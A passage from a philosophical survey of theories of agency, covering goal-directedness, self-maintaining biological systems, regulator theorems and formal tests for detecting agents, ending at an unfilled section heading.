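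The rock doesn't satisfy the Ramsey sentence for the thermostat, because cold air and the dial don't affect it in the right way and it doesn't turn on any heating. Requiring these connections with the outside world helps rule out false candidates. But it still leaves many ways to describe what happens inside a system, and most of the variables in a theory of mind are internal.

David Chalmers developed a better reply in the 1990s, which is that the sentence must also be true of what would have happened in other circumstances. If someone had turned the dial to summer, the thermostat's catch would have risen and the heating would have gone off. We grouped the rock's conditions only after seeing what they were, so the grouping implies nothing about what the rock would have done otherwise. (Some mathematical tests of agency use causal graphs to check what would have happened in other circumstances.)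 Chalmers found that this requirement isn't enough, because anything containing a reliable clock and a suitable dial can still count as some simple machines. He therefore also required that different parts of the theory correspond to different parts of the system. The rock fails this requirement because "on" and "off" are only names for moments in the history of the whole rock, whereas in the thermostat we can bend the strip without moving the catch.

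These conditions exclude the rock, and the second also counts against the machine with the list, which has no part that stores what it has heard about the bakery. But we still need a reason to insist on them. Lewis thought that some properties are more natural than others regardless of what anyone thinks. On his view, being bent is a genuine state of the strip, but being in *r*₁ or *r*₄ is not a genuine state of the rock. Millhouse's test would exclude the rock for the same reason it excludes the chess-playing boulder. If we rejected the rock's states only because we have no use for them, whether something was an agent would again depend on our interests.

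## Goal-directed behaviour and self-maintaining systems

On a functionalist account, a bacterium is an agent only if something in it plays the roles of belief and desire. It may well have no such states. Yet a bacterium swimming towards sugar seems to be doing something, unlike a pebble carried by a wave. Some philosophers and biologists therefore look for agency in what a system achieves, or in how it maintains itself.

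### Persistence and plasticity

Since the 1940s, philosophers have used two marks to recognise goal-directed behaviour. A system shows *persistence* if it still reaches the same end after something disturbs it, and *plasticity* if it reaches that end from different starting points or by different routes. Both depend on what the system would do in other circumstances, so a single success is not enough to show either.

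Suppose a bacterium swims along a line at 20 micrometres a second, and after each tumble it is equally likely to face up or down the sugar gradient. It swims for an average of two seconds before tumbling when the sugar is rising, but only one when it is falling. An average run therefore covers 40 micrometres up the gradient or 20 down it, so the bacterium gains about 20 micrometres every three seconds. The bacterium doesn't have to represent where the sugar is. The rule works from any starting point, so it still works if somebody stirs the water and moves the bacterium.

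A ball in a bowl also behaves this way. It settles at the bottom wherever you release it and returns there if you push it, but nobody thinks it is trying to reach the bottom.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed that in a goal-directed system the disturbance and the correction must be independent. When you push a ball up the side of a bowl, its new position determines the force that brings it back, so the two aren't independent. When somebody opens a window, the room warms up again only if the thermostat switches on a boiler, and if you cut the wire between them the room stays cold. Nagel's condition therefore excludes the ball but includes the thermostat and the bacterium.

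Systems also differ in whether they can reach the same end by different routes. William James compared Romeo with iron filings near a magnet. If you hold a card between the filings and the magnet, the filings press against the card, but Romeo climbs the wall between him and Juliet or finds a way round it. A thermostat is more like the filings, because it keeps signalling for heat if the boiler breaks. The bacterium is in between, since its random tumbles will eventually take it round a grain of sand.

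This makes goal-directedness a matter of degree. It also doesn't identify the agent, because the mechanism that widens your pupils in the dark is goal-directed too. Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) derives its view of agency from a theory of goal-directed systems, but focuses on hierarchical structure and control from within.

### Bennett's theory of goals

Bennett offers the outline of the theory of goals that he thinks the intentional stance needs.

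The core of Bennett's account is that a thing has a goal only if it does whatever would bring that goal about. A thermostat meets this requirement because it closes its switch when that would warm the room. Bennett points out that Dennett's vending machine doesn't, because it never does anything to get coins into itself. But the thermostat fails Bennett's unity condition, since a single mechanism accounts for everything it does.

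An animal that gets food in many different ways meets the condition. But animals make mistakes, so Bennett doesn't require every attempt to succeed. The animal's situation only has to be similar, given its senses, to ones in which it could get food, and its movement only has to be one that would probably succeed in those situations.

This gives Bennett a way to identify mistakes without looking at the animal's ancestry. Suppose an animal that catches flies also snaps up a piece of bark that blows past. It could be after flies, or after anything small and dark. Bennett would look at the rest of its behaviour. If it catches flies in several other ways but passes up every other chance to eat bark, then flies are its goal and the bark was a mistake. We could do the same for the frog and the lead pellet, where history is compatible with three descriptions. If the frog does nothing else involving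 flies or pellets, there may be no answer, and Bennett can accept that.

Bennett also asks what entitles us to predict anything from a goal. Suppose we have seen an animal run, swim and climb to get food, and now it can get food only by digging. If its past successes were a coincidence, they would give us no reason to expect it to dig. He argues that we do have a reason if its ancestors kept a whole collection of mechanisms because each of them brought in food, or if the animal can learn which movements bring in food. Either condition is enough, so an animal that learns can have goals whatever its ancestry.

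### Burge and the whole organism

The widening of your pupils is still a problem, because something in you is pursuing a goal and you aren't. Tyler Burge deals with this by arguing that agency rests on "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism", which must come from the organism's central capacities and not purely from its subsystems (quoted in the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his 2010 book, *Origins of Objectivity*).

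Burge calls this *primitive agency*, and it doesn't require the organism to represent anything. He thinks perception begins only when an animal can keep track of something despite large changes in what reaches its senses, as when we see a plate as round even from the side. An amoeba that responds to light needn't have this ability. Burge thinks that describing a thermostat or a plant as representing its surroundings correctly or incorrectly adds nothing to our explanation of what it does. The amoeba can still be an agent, because swimming and eating are things it does.

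Burge counts a paramecium's eating as an action because the whole cell turns so that its gullet faces the food. A protein passing through the cell's membrane doesn't count, because it involves only part of the cell. Shivering and sneezing are useful and involve the whole body, but he counts them as passive because they don't normally come from central capacities.

In an animal with a central nervous system, we can roughly identify the central capacities with what that system controls. A paramecium has no nervous system. Its nucleus is the obvious substitute, but the nucleus helps to regulate nearly everything in the cell, including the proteins in the membrane, so we can't use it to separate what the paramecium does from what merely goes on inside it. If "central" just means "belonging to the agent", Burge's account is circular in the way Frankfurt's threatened to be. Burge says he is offering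 a guide to the examples and not a definition, which is fair, but it leaves us without a reason for sorting new cases one way or the other.

### Three conditions for being an agent

Burge also takes for granted that there is a whole organism. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue in *Defining Agency* (2009) that most definitions of agency make the same assumption. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, for example, defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. To apply this definition, we already have to know what perceiving and acting are, and which things make up the system.

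Barandiaran and colleagues' first condition is therefore *individuality*, which means that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A table, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody works there. If an agent's boundary likewise depended on an observer, the observer's own boundary would depend on another observer, and so on. To avoid repeating the regress of interpreters in this way, they look for systems that draw their own boundaries.

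The second condition is *interactional asymmetry*, which means that the system must be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. It needn't supply the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it. Nor can we always find the source by looking for statistical correlations. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, apart from a split second at the start. What matters in that split second is that the diver changes the conditions under which she and her surroundings affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues call this *modulation*, and write it as follows:

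d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>Q</sub>(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H*<sub>T</sub>(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

Here *S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its surroundings, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical because changes in the system and in its surroundings each depend on the states of both. The third is asymmetrical because the system's own state changes some of the conditions, *p*, over a limited time *T*. The diver, for example, uses her muscles to go from solid ground to free fall. If a gust of wind had blown her off, her own state wouldn't have caused the change.

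The third condition is *normativity*. Parkinson's disease can make a person's hand shake. The movement starts in her own body, but it isn't an action. Barandiaran and colleagues think it lacks a norm, meaning a standard by which it could succeed or fail. The standard has to be the system's own, not one that an observer or designer applies to it.

| Case | Marks itself off | Source of the interaction | Meets its own norm | Agent |
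|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits | No |
| Person with a tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming to food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A cell that makes its own membrane

Barandiaran and colleagues also want to describe a mechanism that would pass these tests. They draw on the work of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the early 1970s called a living system *autopoietic*, or self-producing. In the simplest case, chemical reactions inside a cell produce the material for its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue.

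It sounds circular to explain the membrane by the reactions and the reactions by the membrane, but a made-up cell shows why it isn't. Suppose the membrane loses a tenth of its material every hour. While at least 60 units remain, the reactions add 10 units an hour. Below 60, the chemicals leak out and the reactions stop. If there are *m* units now, an hour later there will be:

0.9*m* + 10, if *m* is at least 60

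0.9*m*, if *m* is less than 60

A cell with 100 units of membrane stays at 100. If an accident leaves it with 80, it will have 82 after an hour and about 98 after a day. If the accident leaves it with 50, it will have 45 after an hour and only about 4 after a day. The amount of membrane at any moment depends on the amount an hour earlier, never on the amount at that same moment, so the loop is causal, like the one between the heater and the temperature of the room.

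No cell could have made the first membrane, but fatty molecules in water form closed bubbles on their own. So the loop can get started, unlike the club whose members all had to be elected by existing members. There is no constitutive circle either, because the reactions and the membrane aren't agents. If the cell is an agent, that is because of how they work together.

Barandiaran and colleagues turn this into a general definition. They start with a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the rest. In the made-up cell, the reactions and the repair of the membrane belong to the network. The supply of sugar doesn't, because it would continue without the cell. The network also depends on certain conditions in its surroundings. It is an agent if it changes how it interacts with those surroundings in ways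 that help maintain some of its own processes.

The made-up cell isn't an agent yet, because it repairs itself but never changes how it interacts with its surroundings. A candle flame has the same shortcoming. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, but the flame goes out when the wax runs low. A cell that pumps out ions when they build up, or swims towards more sugar, meets the definition.

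Barandiaran and colleagues claim that the definition isn't circular, and they seem to be right, because it refers to processes, dependence and maintenance but not to agents, goals or beliefs. The definition also works better for Swampman than selection-based theories did, because he maintains himself from the moment he appears.

The ball in the bowl is in equilibrium at the bottom and needs nothing to stay there, but a cell in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) proposes that in agents, goals replace equilibria and norms replace laws. He points out that a whispered word carrying about a billionth of a joule can set millions of people moving, while pushing them the same distance would take at least a billion joules. This shows that the energy comes from the people. But a thermostat's tiny current also releases a great deal of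 heat, so the mismatch between the energy in the signal and the energy it releases can't be what makes people agents.

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that the whole system has to do the regulating, because a part that follows a fixed rule regardless of the state of the rest is like an outside constraint on it. Their table therefore specifies a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. A bacterium that swam towards sugar in the same way however much it had already absorbed might not qualify as an agent. They leave open what to say about reflexes, which are useful to an animal but work independently of most of it. This is the same problem that Burge's account faces over central capacities, though Barandiaran and colleagues do say what to look for.

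### Who draws the boundary

Barandiaran and colleagues wanted an agent to define its own boundary, but their definition may still leave part of that boundary for observers to decide. A beaver's dam falls apart unless the beaver repairs it, and the beaver depends on the pond behind the dam for safety. Read literally, the definition seems to make the dam part of the agent. Barandiaran and colleagues raise this kind of question but don't settle it.

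A beaver can build another dam if it loses one, but it dies within minutes without its heart. If we use this difference to count the heart as part of the system and exclude the dam, we have to decide how quickly a system must run down without something for that thing to be part of it. The equations require a similar decision, because we can treat the leakiness of a membrane as a condition that the cell modulates or as another variable in its state. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this is "often a matter of choice for the modeler".

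They think a good definition should let us take a mathematical model with unlabelled variables and work out almost automatically where the agent is, what its norms are and whether it is acting. They don't claim to have met this demanding standard.

These choices do less harm than the regress of observers would. Once we have fixed the list of processes and the timescale, we can find out by experiment which of them depend on which. Two biologists may disagree about whether to include the dam, but neither of them keeps the beaver alive by including it. (Some computer scientists go further and argue that conditions like these hold only relative to choices that an observer has already made.)

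### What makes a norm a norm

Using the word "norm" may assume the purpose that the account was meant to explain. The made-up cell will fall apart if its membrane drops below 60 units. That is a fact about its chemistry, and it doesn't obviously follow that the membrane *ought* to stay above 60.

Barandiaran and colleagues reply that a cell can fail to recover from an injury, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature, and that a cell will stop existing unless it keeps doing something. They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote of metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett traces this idea from Jonas into enactive theory, which explains minds by how organisms actively deal with their surroundings. He finds a problematic ambiguity in how the theory's supporters define value and norm.

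They could mean at least two things by "norm". A norm could be a limit that a system must stay within to survive, together with whatever the system does to stay within it. The figure of 60 units is such a limit, and it would exist even if nobody had ever studied the cell. Or a norm could be a reason for the cell to survive, which nothing in the chemistry provides. Dennett's free-floating rationales can be read in the same two ways. The first sense is enough to distinguish a bacterium swimming to food from a hand that shakes, and an account of agency needs the second only if being an agent means having something worth pursuing.

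Even on the first reading, survival doesn't cover everything agents do. Pacific salmon wear themselves out swimming upstream to spawn, and then die. Natural selection explains this easily, but the salmon's own survival doesn't. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for other norms, because habits and patterns of brain activity can also be self-maintaining processes. That might explain why someone smokes, since each cigarette strengthens the habit even as it damages her lungs. It is harder to apply to these salmon, because they make the journey only once.

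Some biologists object to this way of thinking. They argue that an organism's ability to pursue goals explains nothing, and is itself something for natural selection to explain. But selection explains why there are organisms that repair themselves and look for food, whether or not these activities are what makes them agents.

### Whether machines could qualify

A thermostat keeps the room warm, but it would last just as well if the room were cold. Dennett's improved thermostat, which buys its own fuel, comes closer to maintaining itself, though it still burns the fuel to heat the room and not to keep itself running. A chess program wins or loses by a standard its programmers chose. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as a fixed function it has to maximise.

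A critic could complain that this excludes machines by definition. But they hold that being alive is sufficient for agency, not that it is necessary. Suppose a robot tends to circle a lamp. Each circuit strengthens the connections that make it circle, and they fade if it stops. If the robot also changed course whenever something threatened the pattern, the pattern would be maintaining itself through what the robot did. An engineer would have built the robot, but the norm would come from how it worked. (Whether language models have anything comparable depends on what they maintain.)

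It is less clear why a norm has to start inside the system to count. People take on norms from their parents and employers, and Barandiaran and colleagues accept this if the person internalises the norm and it makes some difference to her whether she succeeds or fails. They would need to explain why a machine couldn't internalise a norm from its designers in the same way.

### Regulators and models

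A system that keeps something steady is a *regulator*. In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that nothing can regulate a system well unless it is a model of that system. If so, a bacterium would have to contain a model of its surroundings, and the accounts that do without representation would be hard to defend.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is weaker than the slogan. According to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), it says that the simplest of the regulators that keep the outcome as predictable as possible must be a *homomorphic image*, a kind of simplified copy, of the system it regulates. Suppose a greenhouse controller turns on a heater in frost or cool weather, does nothing in mild weather and opens a vent in hot weather. Its three responses correspond to the four kinds of weather, with frost and cool weather merged. The theorem also assumes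 that the regulator detects the system's state perfectly, which no bacterium can do.

Valentino Braitenberg described an apparent counterexample, a toy vehicle with light sensors that drive its wheels. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so the vehicle turns towards a lamp, although nothing in it looks like a model of where the lamp is.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a different result that covers such cases. Whenever a system succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. For a thermostat, the observer could match the bent strip with "the room is too cold" and the straight strip with "the room is warm enough". The result holds whether the system is regulating its surroundings or its own internal state. But the interpretation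 may be trivial. If a room is so cold that its heater should always be on, the observer can credit the heater with a single belief that never changes.

This reintroduces an interpreter, since Virgo and colleagues say that the observer imposes the model from outside, but it doesn't reintroduce the regress. The theorem starts with a system that already regulates successfully, and derives from that success that an interpretation is possible. If regulation makes something an agent, the thermostat's or bacterium's "beliefs" are an optional description of it. They would matter only to someone who thought that agents must have beliefs, and that person would be unlikely to accept the heater's single belief as the kind required.

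Because the theorem assumes a successful regulator, it can't explain how regulators arise. Horibe and Suzuki (2025) try to fill this gap in *Agency at the Interface*. They begin with *coarse-graining*, which means replacing many details with a few overall quantities, as physicists do when they give a gas's temperature instead of the speed of every molecule. Usually an observer does this, but Horibe and Suzuki think that some systems do it for themselves. A cell's chemistry responds to certain overall quantities rather than to molecular details, and those quantities then limit what the molecules can do. They call this limiting effect *downward causation*, but they don't suppose that it involves any new physical force.

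In their view, an agent's dynamics also anticipate a future state, and the agent corrects itself when the actual state differs. Bacteria normally swim towards sugars and amino acids, but swim away when these become so concentrated that they upset the cell's balance of water or acidity. An observer who modelled the bacterium as simply seeking sugar would wrongly predict that it keeps swimming towards it. Horibe and Suzuki characterise agency by such differences between a system's own dynamics and an observer's model of them. They put artificial systems at the other end of a spectrum, even those that learn to compress their inputs into a few useful quantities, because designers choose what these systems are for.

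Their proposal is a conceptual framework with a hypothesis, the central loop, at its core, and it doesn't yet show a regulator arising from something that wasn't one. One of their best examples is the bacterium *E. coli*, which turns down its genes for using oxygen when the temperature rises, before the oxygen has run out. In its natural surroundings, warmth usually means that oxygen will soon be scarce. But when warmth is no longer followed by a lack of oxygen, the bacteria evolve to respond to it less, so natural selection seems to explain where this regulator came from at least as well as the loop does.

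## Mathematical tests of agency and the observer they assume

Barandiaran and colleagues hoped that we could almost automatically find the agent in a mathematical model with unlabelled variables. Several computer scientists have since proposed tests that a machine could carry out. These tests show how much an observer has to decide before asking whether something is an agent. They also show whether the observer has to be an agent.

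### Every behaviour has a goal that fits it

An obvious test is to ask whether a system does whatever would best achieve some goal. Unfortunately, everything passes. Suppose a thermostat can detect only whether the room is cold or warm, and can only turn the heating on or off. It could follow four fixed rules, and each is the best way to achieve something:

| When it is cold | When it is warm | A goal that this rule serves best |
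|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Keep the room comfortable |
| On | On | Burn as much fuel as possible |
| Off | Off | Burn as little fuel as possible |
| Off | On | Make the room as uncomfortable as possible |

A thermostat jammed in the "on" position follows the second rule perfectly. More complicated systems may follow rules that serve no goal we would think of, but we can always invent a goal that gives a point for following the rule exactly and nothing for anything else.

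In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) pair a system with an imaginary environment that sometimes produces a success signal, and ask which behaviour makes success most probable. They prove that for any deterministic system, there is an environment in which its behaviour is better than every alternative. In that environment, success becomes impossible as soon as the system departs from what it actually does. So we can't pick out agents just by looking for behaviour that is optimal for *some* goal.

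Dennett's lectern, which can be described as wanting to stay where it is, is a simple case of the same problem. A test of agency therefore has to limit which goals count, or penalize explanations that rely on far-fetched ones. The limits or penalties have to be in place before the test begins.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of explaining what a system does. The *device* explanation describes how the system responds to each input. The *agent* explanation describes the system's goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best step towards it.

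For a falling stone, the device explanation is better, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. For AlphaGo's policy network, the part of a Go program that can choose moves without looking ahead, the agent explanation is better. Describing the network as a device would take a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The thermostat is a borderline case because the two explanations are about equally simple.

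Orseau and colleagues give the comparison to a mechanical observer, a program that applies Bayes' rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Here is a much simplified case. The program watches a system make ten moves. The agent explanation gave each of these moves a probability of 0.9, and the device explanation gave each a probability of 0.5. The probabilities of all ten moves are then:

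Agent: 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.349

Device: 0.5<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.00098

The agent explanation made the moves about 357 times more probable, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in its favour by 357. If the program started with even odds, they are now 357:1, a 99.7% probability that the system is an agent. But if it started with a probability of one in a thousand, the odds rise from 1:999 to 357:999, a probability of only about 26%.

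So two observers can see the same moves, agree about what each explanation predicts, and still reach opposite verdicts. More evidence would lead them to agree. After ten more moves like the first ten, even the sceptical observer would put the probability above 99%.

### The triangle and the balloons

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanation allows only four goals, one for each balloon. For each goal, the program works out the best moves from every square, allowing for occasional mistakes by the triangle. Under the device explanation, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the square ahead. That makes 24 possible situations, and the program learns what the triangle tends to do in each.

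Orseau and colleagues started with even odds and tried several paths. They report the results as logarithms, which convert to these approximate ratios:

| Path | Better explanation | How many times more probable it made the moves |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 |
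| Heading for one balloon, then another, if agents can change goals | Agent | 700 trillion |
| The same path, if agents can't change goals | Device | 1 trillion |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 |

The program also gave the label "device" to a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall. A simple rule for turning explains its path without reference to a goal, although someone might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

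The path that changes direction gives the most revealing result. The triangle makes the same moves in both cases, but the verdict depends on whether the observer allows for agents that change their minds. People do change their minds, so allowing for this is reasonable, but the assumption does not come from the triangle's path.

The result for random moves shows a different limitation. The program only compares two explanations with each other, so it can strongly favor one even when both predict poorly. Neither explanation predicted the random moves as well as assuming that all four directions were equally likely, but the program still gave "device" a 92% probability.

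The result also depends on the list of goals. Suppose we added a fifth goal, to run in circles exactly as the triangle did, so that each of its 25 steps was the only best one. By Orseau and colleagues' formula, an agent with this goal would take those steps with probability 1/26. With five equally likely goals, the agent explanation would give the path a probability of at least 1/130, while the device explanation gives it only about one in 66 million. This would reverse the result, putting the agent explanation ahead by a factor of about half a million.

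We could prevent this by making the new goal extremely improbable from the start. For a more general version of the test, Orseau and colleagues suggest that an explanation's starting probability should halve with every extra bit in its description. This penalises far-fetched goals. But a device description can include a general-purpose planning program, so we can redescribe any agent as a device by adding a fixed number of bits, however long we watch it. We could discourage this by penalising devices for computing time, but if agents can plan without penalty, everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for each bit of a goal's description.

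These adjustments are sensible, but the behaviour being explained doesn't determine them. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues question whether this test can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. Their theorem shows that we can't rely on the test without the restrictions on goals. It doesn't show that the verdicts about the balloons are wrong, since running in circles is a poor way to reach a balloon.

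### Changing the world and watching for a response

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues make two other objections to this test in *Discovering Agents* (2022). If a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour already has such a short description that no goal could shorten it. The test also considers only what the system does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, so it might count as an agent whose goal is to stop the water.

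But the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose that agents are systems that would adapt their *policy*, the rule by which they choose what to do, if their actions influenced the world differently.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can try to go left or right, but the squares are icy. It goes the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. There is a 90% chance that some cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, which is 70%. An experimenter can now change how the world works:

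| Change | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% | Right |
| The cheese is usually on the left | 70% | 30% | Left |
| The ice usually reverses the mouse's direction | 70% | 30% | Left |
| Both | 30% | 70% | Right |

If she changes the ice and the mouse's policy changes, she draws an arrow from the ice to the policy on a *causal graph*, a diagram of what affects what. She does the same for the position of the cheese.

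She can also find out which of these the mouse cares about for its own sake. Suppose she stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If the mouse still adapts to changes in how to get cheese when nothing further depends on getting it, then cheese is its goal.

Kenton and colleagues say that the mouse must be "aware" of each change, which seems to assume that it has beliefs. But they explain how to avoid this assumption. The experimenter leaves a change in place for many trials, so that the mouse has an opportunity to learn, and then observes what it does once its behaviour has settled. She doesn't need to know what the mouse believes.

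To apply the test to a thermostat, we could replace the heater with a machine that cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the machine on when the room was cold, making it colder. Its policy hasn't adapted, so it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the new machine, they would have built a thermostat that switched it on when the room was warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a program for good results, because the training process adapts but the finished program usually doesn't.

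There is no regress, because the thermostat doesn't inherit its designers' agency, and the designers pass the test themselves, since they would adapt. The result for living things is more surprising. If sugar became poisonous, a single bacterium might keep swimming towards it until it died, although its descendants might evolve to avoid sugar. By the same reasoning, the bacterium would not be an agent by itself, but the bacterium together with natural selection would be. Many biologists would say that this identifies the wrong thing as the agent.

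Kenton and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, their method finds every decision and goal in a system and doesn't report any that aren't there. They assume, among other things, that agents always make the best choice and that only decisions respond to changes in this way. Under weaker assumptions, the method may find decisions where there are none. It also wrongly counts a human and a robot as one agent if they share the same goal.

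Kenton and colleagues' test can find different numbers of agents in the same program, depending on how much detail we include. Some learning programs have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. On a detailed graph, these are two agents, because the actor chooses actions to get high estimates from the critic, and the critic adjusts its estimates to make them accurate. On a simpler graph that leaves out the critic's estimates, there is one agent, which chooses actions to get rewards. Kenton and colleagues regard both graphs as accurate.

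The choice of variables can also change what an agent appears to want. If we left the cheese out of the mouse's graph, the mouse's position would look like its goal. Kenton and colleagues accept that labels such as "decision" and "goal" are meaningful only relative to the chosen variables. The experimenter must also separate single events, such as where the mouse goes this time, from the rules that govern them, such as how slippery the ice is. When zac_kenton (2022) presented the work on the AI Alignment Forum, Ryan Carey commented that the idea works well when the variables divide neatly in this way.

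### Reading beliefs into a machine

Another group of researchers asks when we can consistently treat a system *as if* it were an agent. They leave open whether a "true" agent would need something more. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start with a machine whose internal workings we fully understand, and ask whether we can read its states as beliefs. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which someone has to choose actions without being able to see everything that matters.)

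A reading has to meet two conditions. Whenever the machine receives an input, the belief we ascribe to it must change as Bayes' rule requires. And the machine must always do what would be best for its goal if that belief were true.

A simple made-up example is a machine with a counter that starts at zero. Each second the machine receives a signal, L or R. An L adds one to the counter and an R subtracts one. The machine points left if the counter is above zero and right otherwise.

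Suppose we say that the machine wants to point at some cheese, which is hidden on the left or the right, and that it takes each signal to be correct 80% of the time. Each L then makes "left" four times more likely relative to "right", because 0.8 is four times 0.2. So when the counter is at *n*, we can say that the machine believes the cheese is on the left with this probability:

P(left) = 4<sup>*n*</sup> / (4<sup>*n*</sup> + 1)

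This is 50% when the counter is at 0, 80% when it is at 1 and about 94% when it is at 2. Bayes' rule gives the same figures, since someone who was 80% sure and received another L should become about 94% sure. The machine also always points to a side at least as likely as the other. If we had said that a counter at 2 meant 85%, the reading would have been inconsistent.

Consistency therefore rules out some readings but leaves many others. We could say that the machine takes the signals to be 90% reliable, and replace each 4 in the formula with a 9. Or we could say that the signals are about a cat, that L means the cat is probably on the right, and that the machine wants to point away from it. Nothing the machine does could show which of these readings is correct.

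Biehl and Virgo accept this and define an agent as a system together with an interpretation of it. The same counter is therefore one agent when interpreted as looking for cheese and a different agent when interpreted as avoiding a cat.

The beliefs also don't have to be true. The readings would be just as consistent if there were no cheese or cat near the machine, because they depend only on how the machine works. Dennett's method, by contrast, starts with what a creature ought to believe given its surroundings. Biehl and Virgo's definition is also stricter than his in one way, since it requires the beliefs to follow Bayes' rule exactly, which most people's beliefs probably don't. But Biehl and Virgo offer it only as one example of a precise definition, and don't claim that all agents are rational or have beliefs.

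McGregor and colleagues look only at outward behaviour, and find that the beliefs we should ascribe to a system can depend unexpectedly on its goal. Suppose a robot has to deliver a message at least once. Its first attempt works nine times out of ten, but the robot can't tell whether it worked. If the first attempt worked, pressing button A would deliver the message again. If it failed, only pressing button B would deliver the message. The robot should press B, because pressing A delivers the message only if it has already been delivered.

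Someone who saw the robot press B might think it believed its first attempt had failed, although the chance of failure was only 10%. McGregor and colleagues prove that this kind of interpretation is always possible for a system that behaves optimally. We can say that it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule if we also say that it always assumes it hasn't succeeded yet.

They think their framework mainly lacks a way to say which readings are better. A non-random system can always be read as believing that it must do exactly what it does or fail, but this reading is hardly ever useful. They suspect that the answer involves the limits on what a system can remember or compute.

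A version of a well-known puzzle shows why a system's limits matter. A driver needs to take the second exit from a motorway, but the two exits look the same and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always takes an exit he will leave too early, and if he never does he will drive past both. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gives him a 25% chance of getting home. With a good memory, he would have no reason to toss a coin. So we may be able to make sense of a system's behaviour only once we know its limits, which are facts about the system rather than about whoever is watching it.

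### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that all such tests depend on choices made in advance, which they call a *reference frame*. They start with the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed, but split the third into having a goal and adapting to pursue it. They argue that we can't check any of the resulting four properties until we have made a choice:

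| Property | What we have to choose | How the choice makes a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Where the system ends | A stick in someone's hand can count as part of her or as part of her surroundings |
| Source of action | Which causal variables to include | One set of variables may reveal an agent where another doesn't |
| Normativity | Which goals are meaningful | A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° either has that as its goal or has no goal |
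| Adaptivity | Which changes in behaviour count | A program with a fixed response to each input either adapts to its inputs or never changes |

On the third property, Abel and colleagues point out that a rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or goals that help us predict something.

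They conclude that whether something is an agent always depends on the frame, and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. The first claim is much easier to defend than the second. The stick example shows that a person can have more than one reasonable boundary, but not that every boundary is equally reasonable. Barandiaran and colleagues would add that an organism's own processes help to settle where it ends, even if those processes leave some choice about whether to count a beaver's dam as part of the beaver.

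The verdict on some systems may also stay the same when we change the frame. Abel and colleagues claim only that *many* systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another, and that *nearly all* agents have several plausible boundaries. A woman walking to the beach may count as an agent whether or not we include her stick, and whether we say her goal is to swim or to cool down. Jones and Brown similarly disagreed about what Ella believed, but not about whether she believed anything. If something is an agent in every frame that anyone has a reason to use, it matters little that someone could invent a frame in which it isn't.

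A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second relative to a train moving at 30 metres per second is moving at 31 metres per second relative to the ground. Neither speed is more correct, but physics has an exact rule for converting one into the other. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for frames of agency. They say their argument is purely philosophical so far, and they leave it to future work to define frames mathematically and decide how we should choose among them.

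### Does an agent have to choose the frame?

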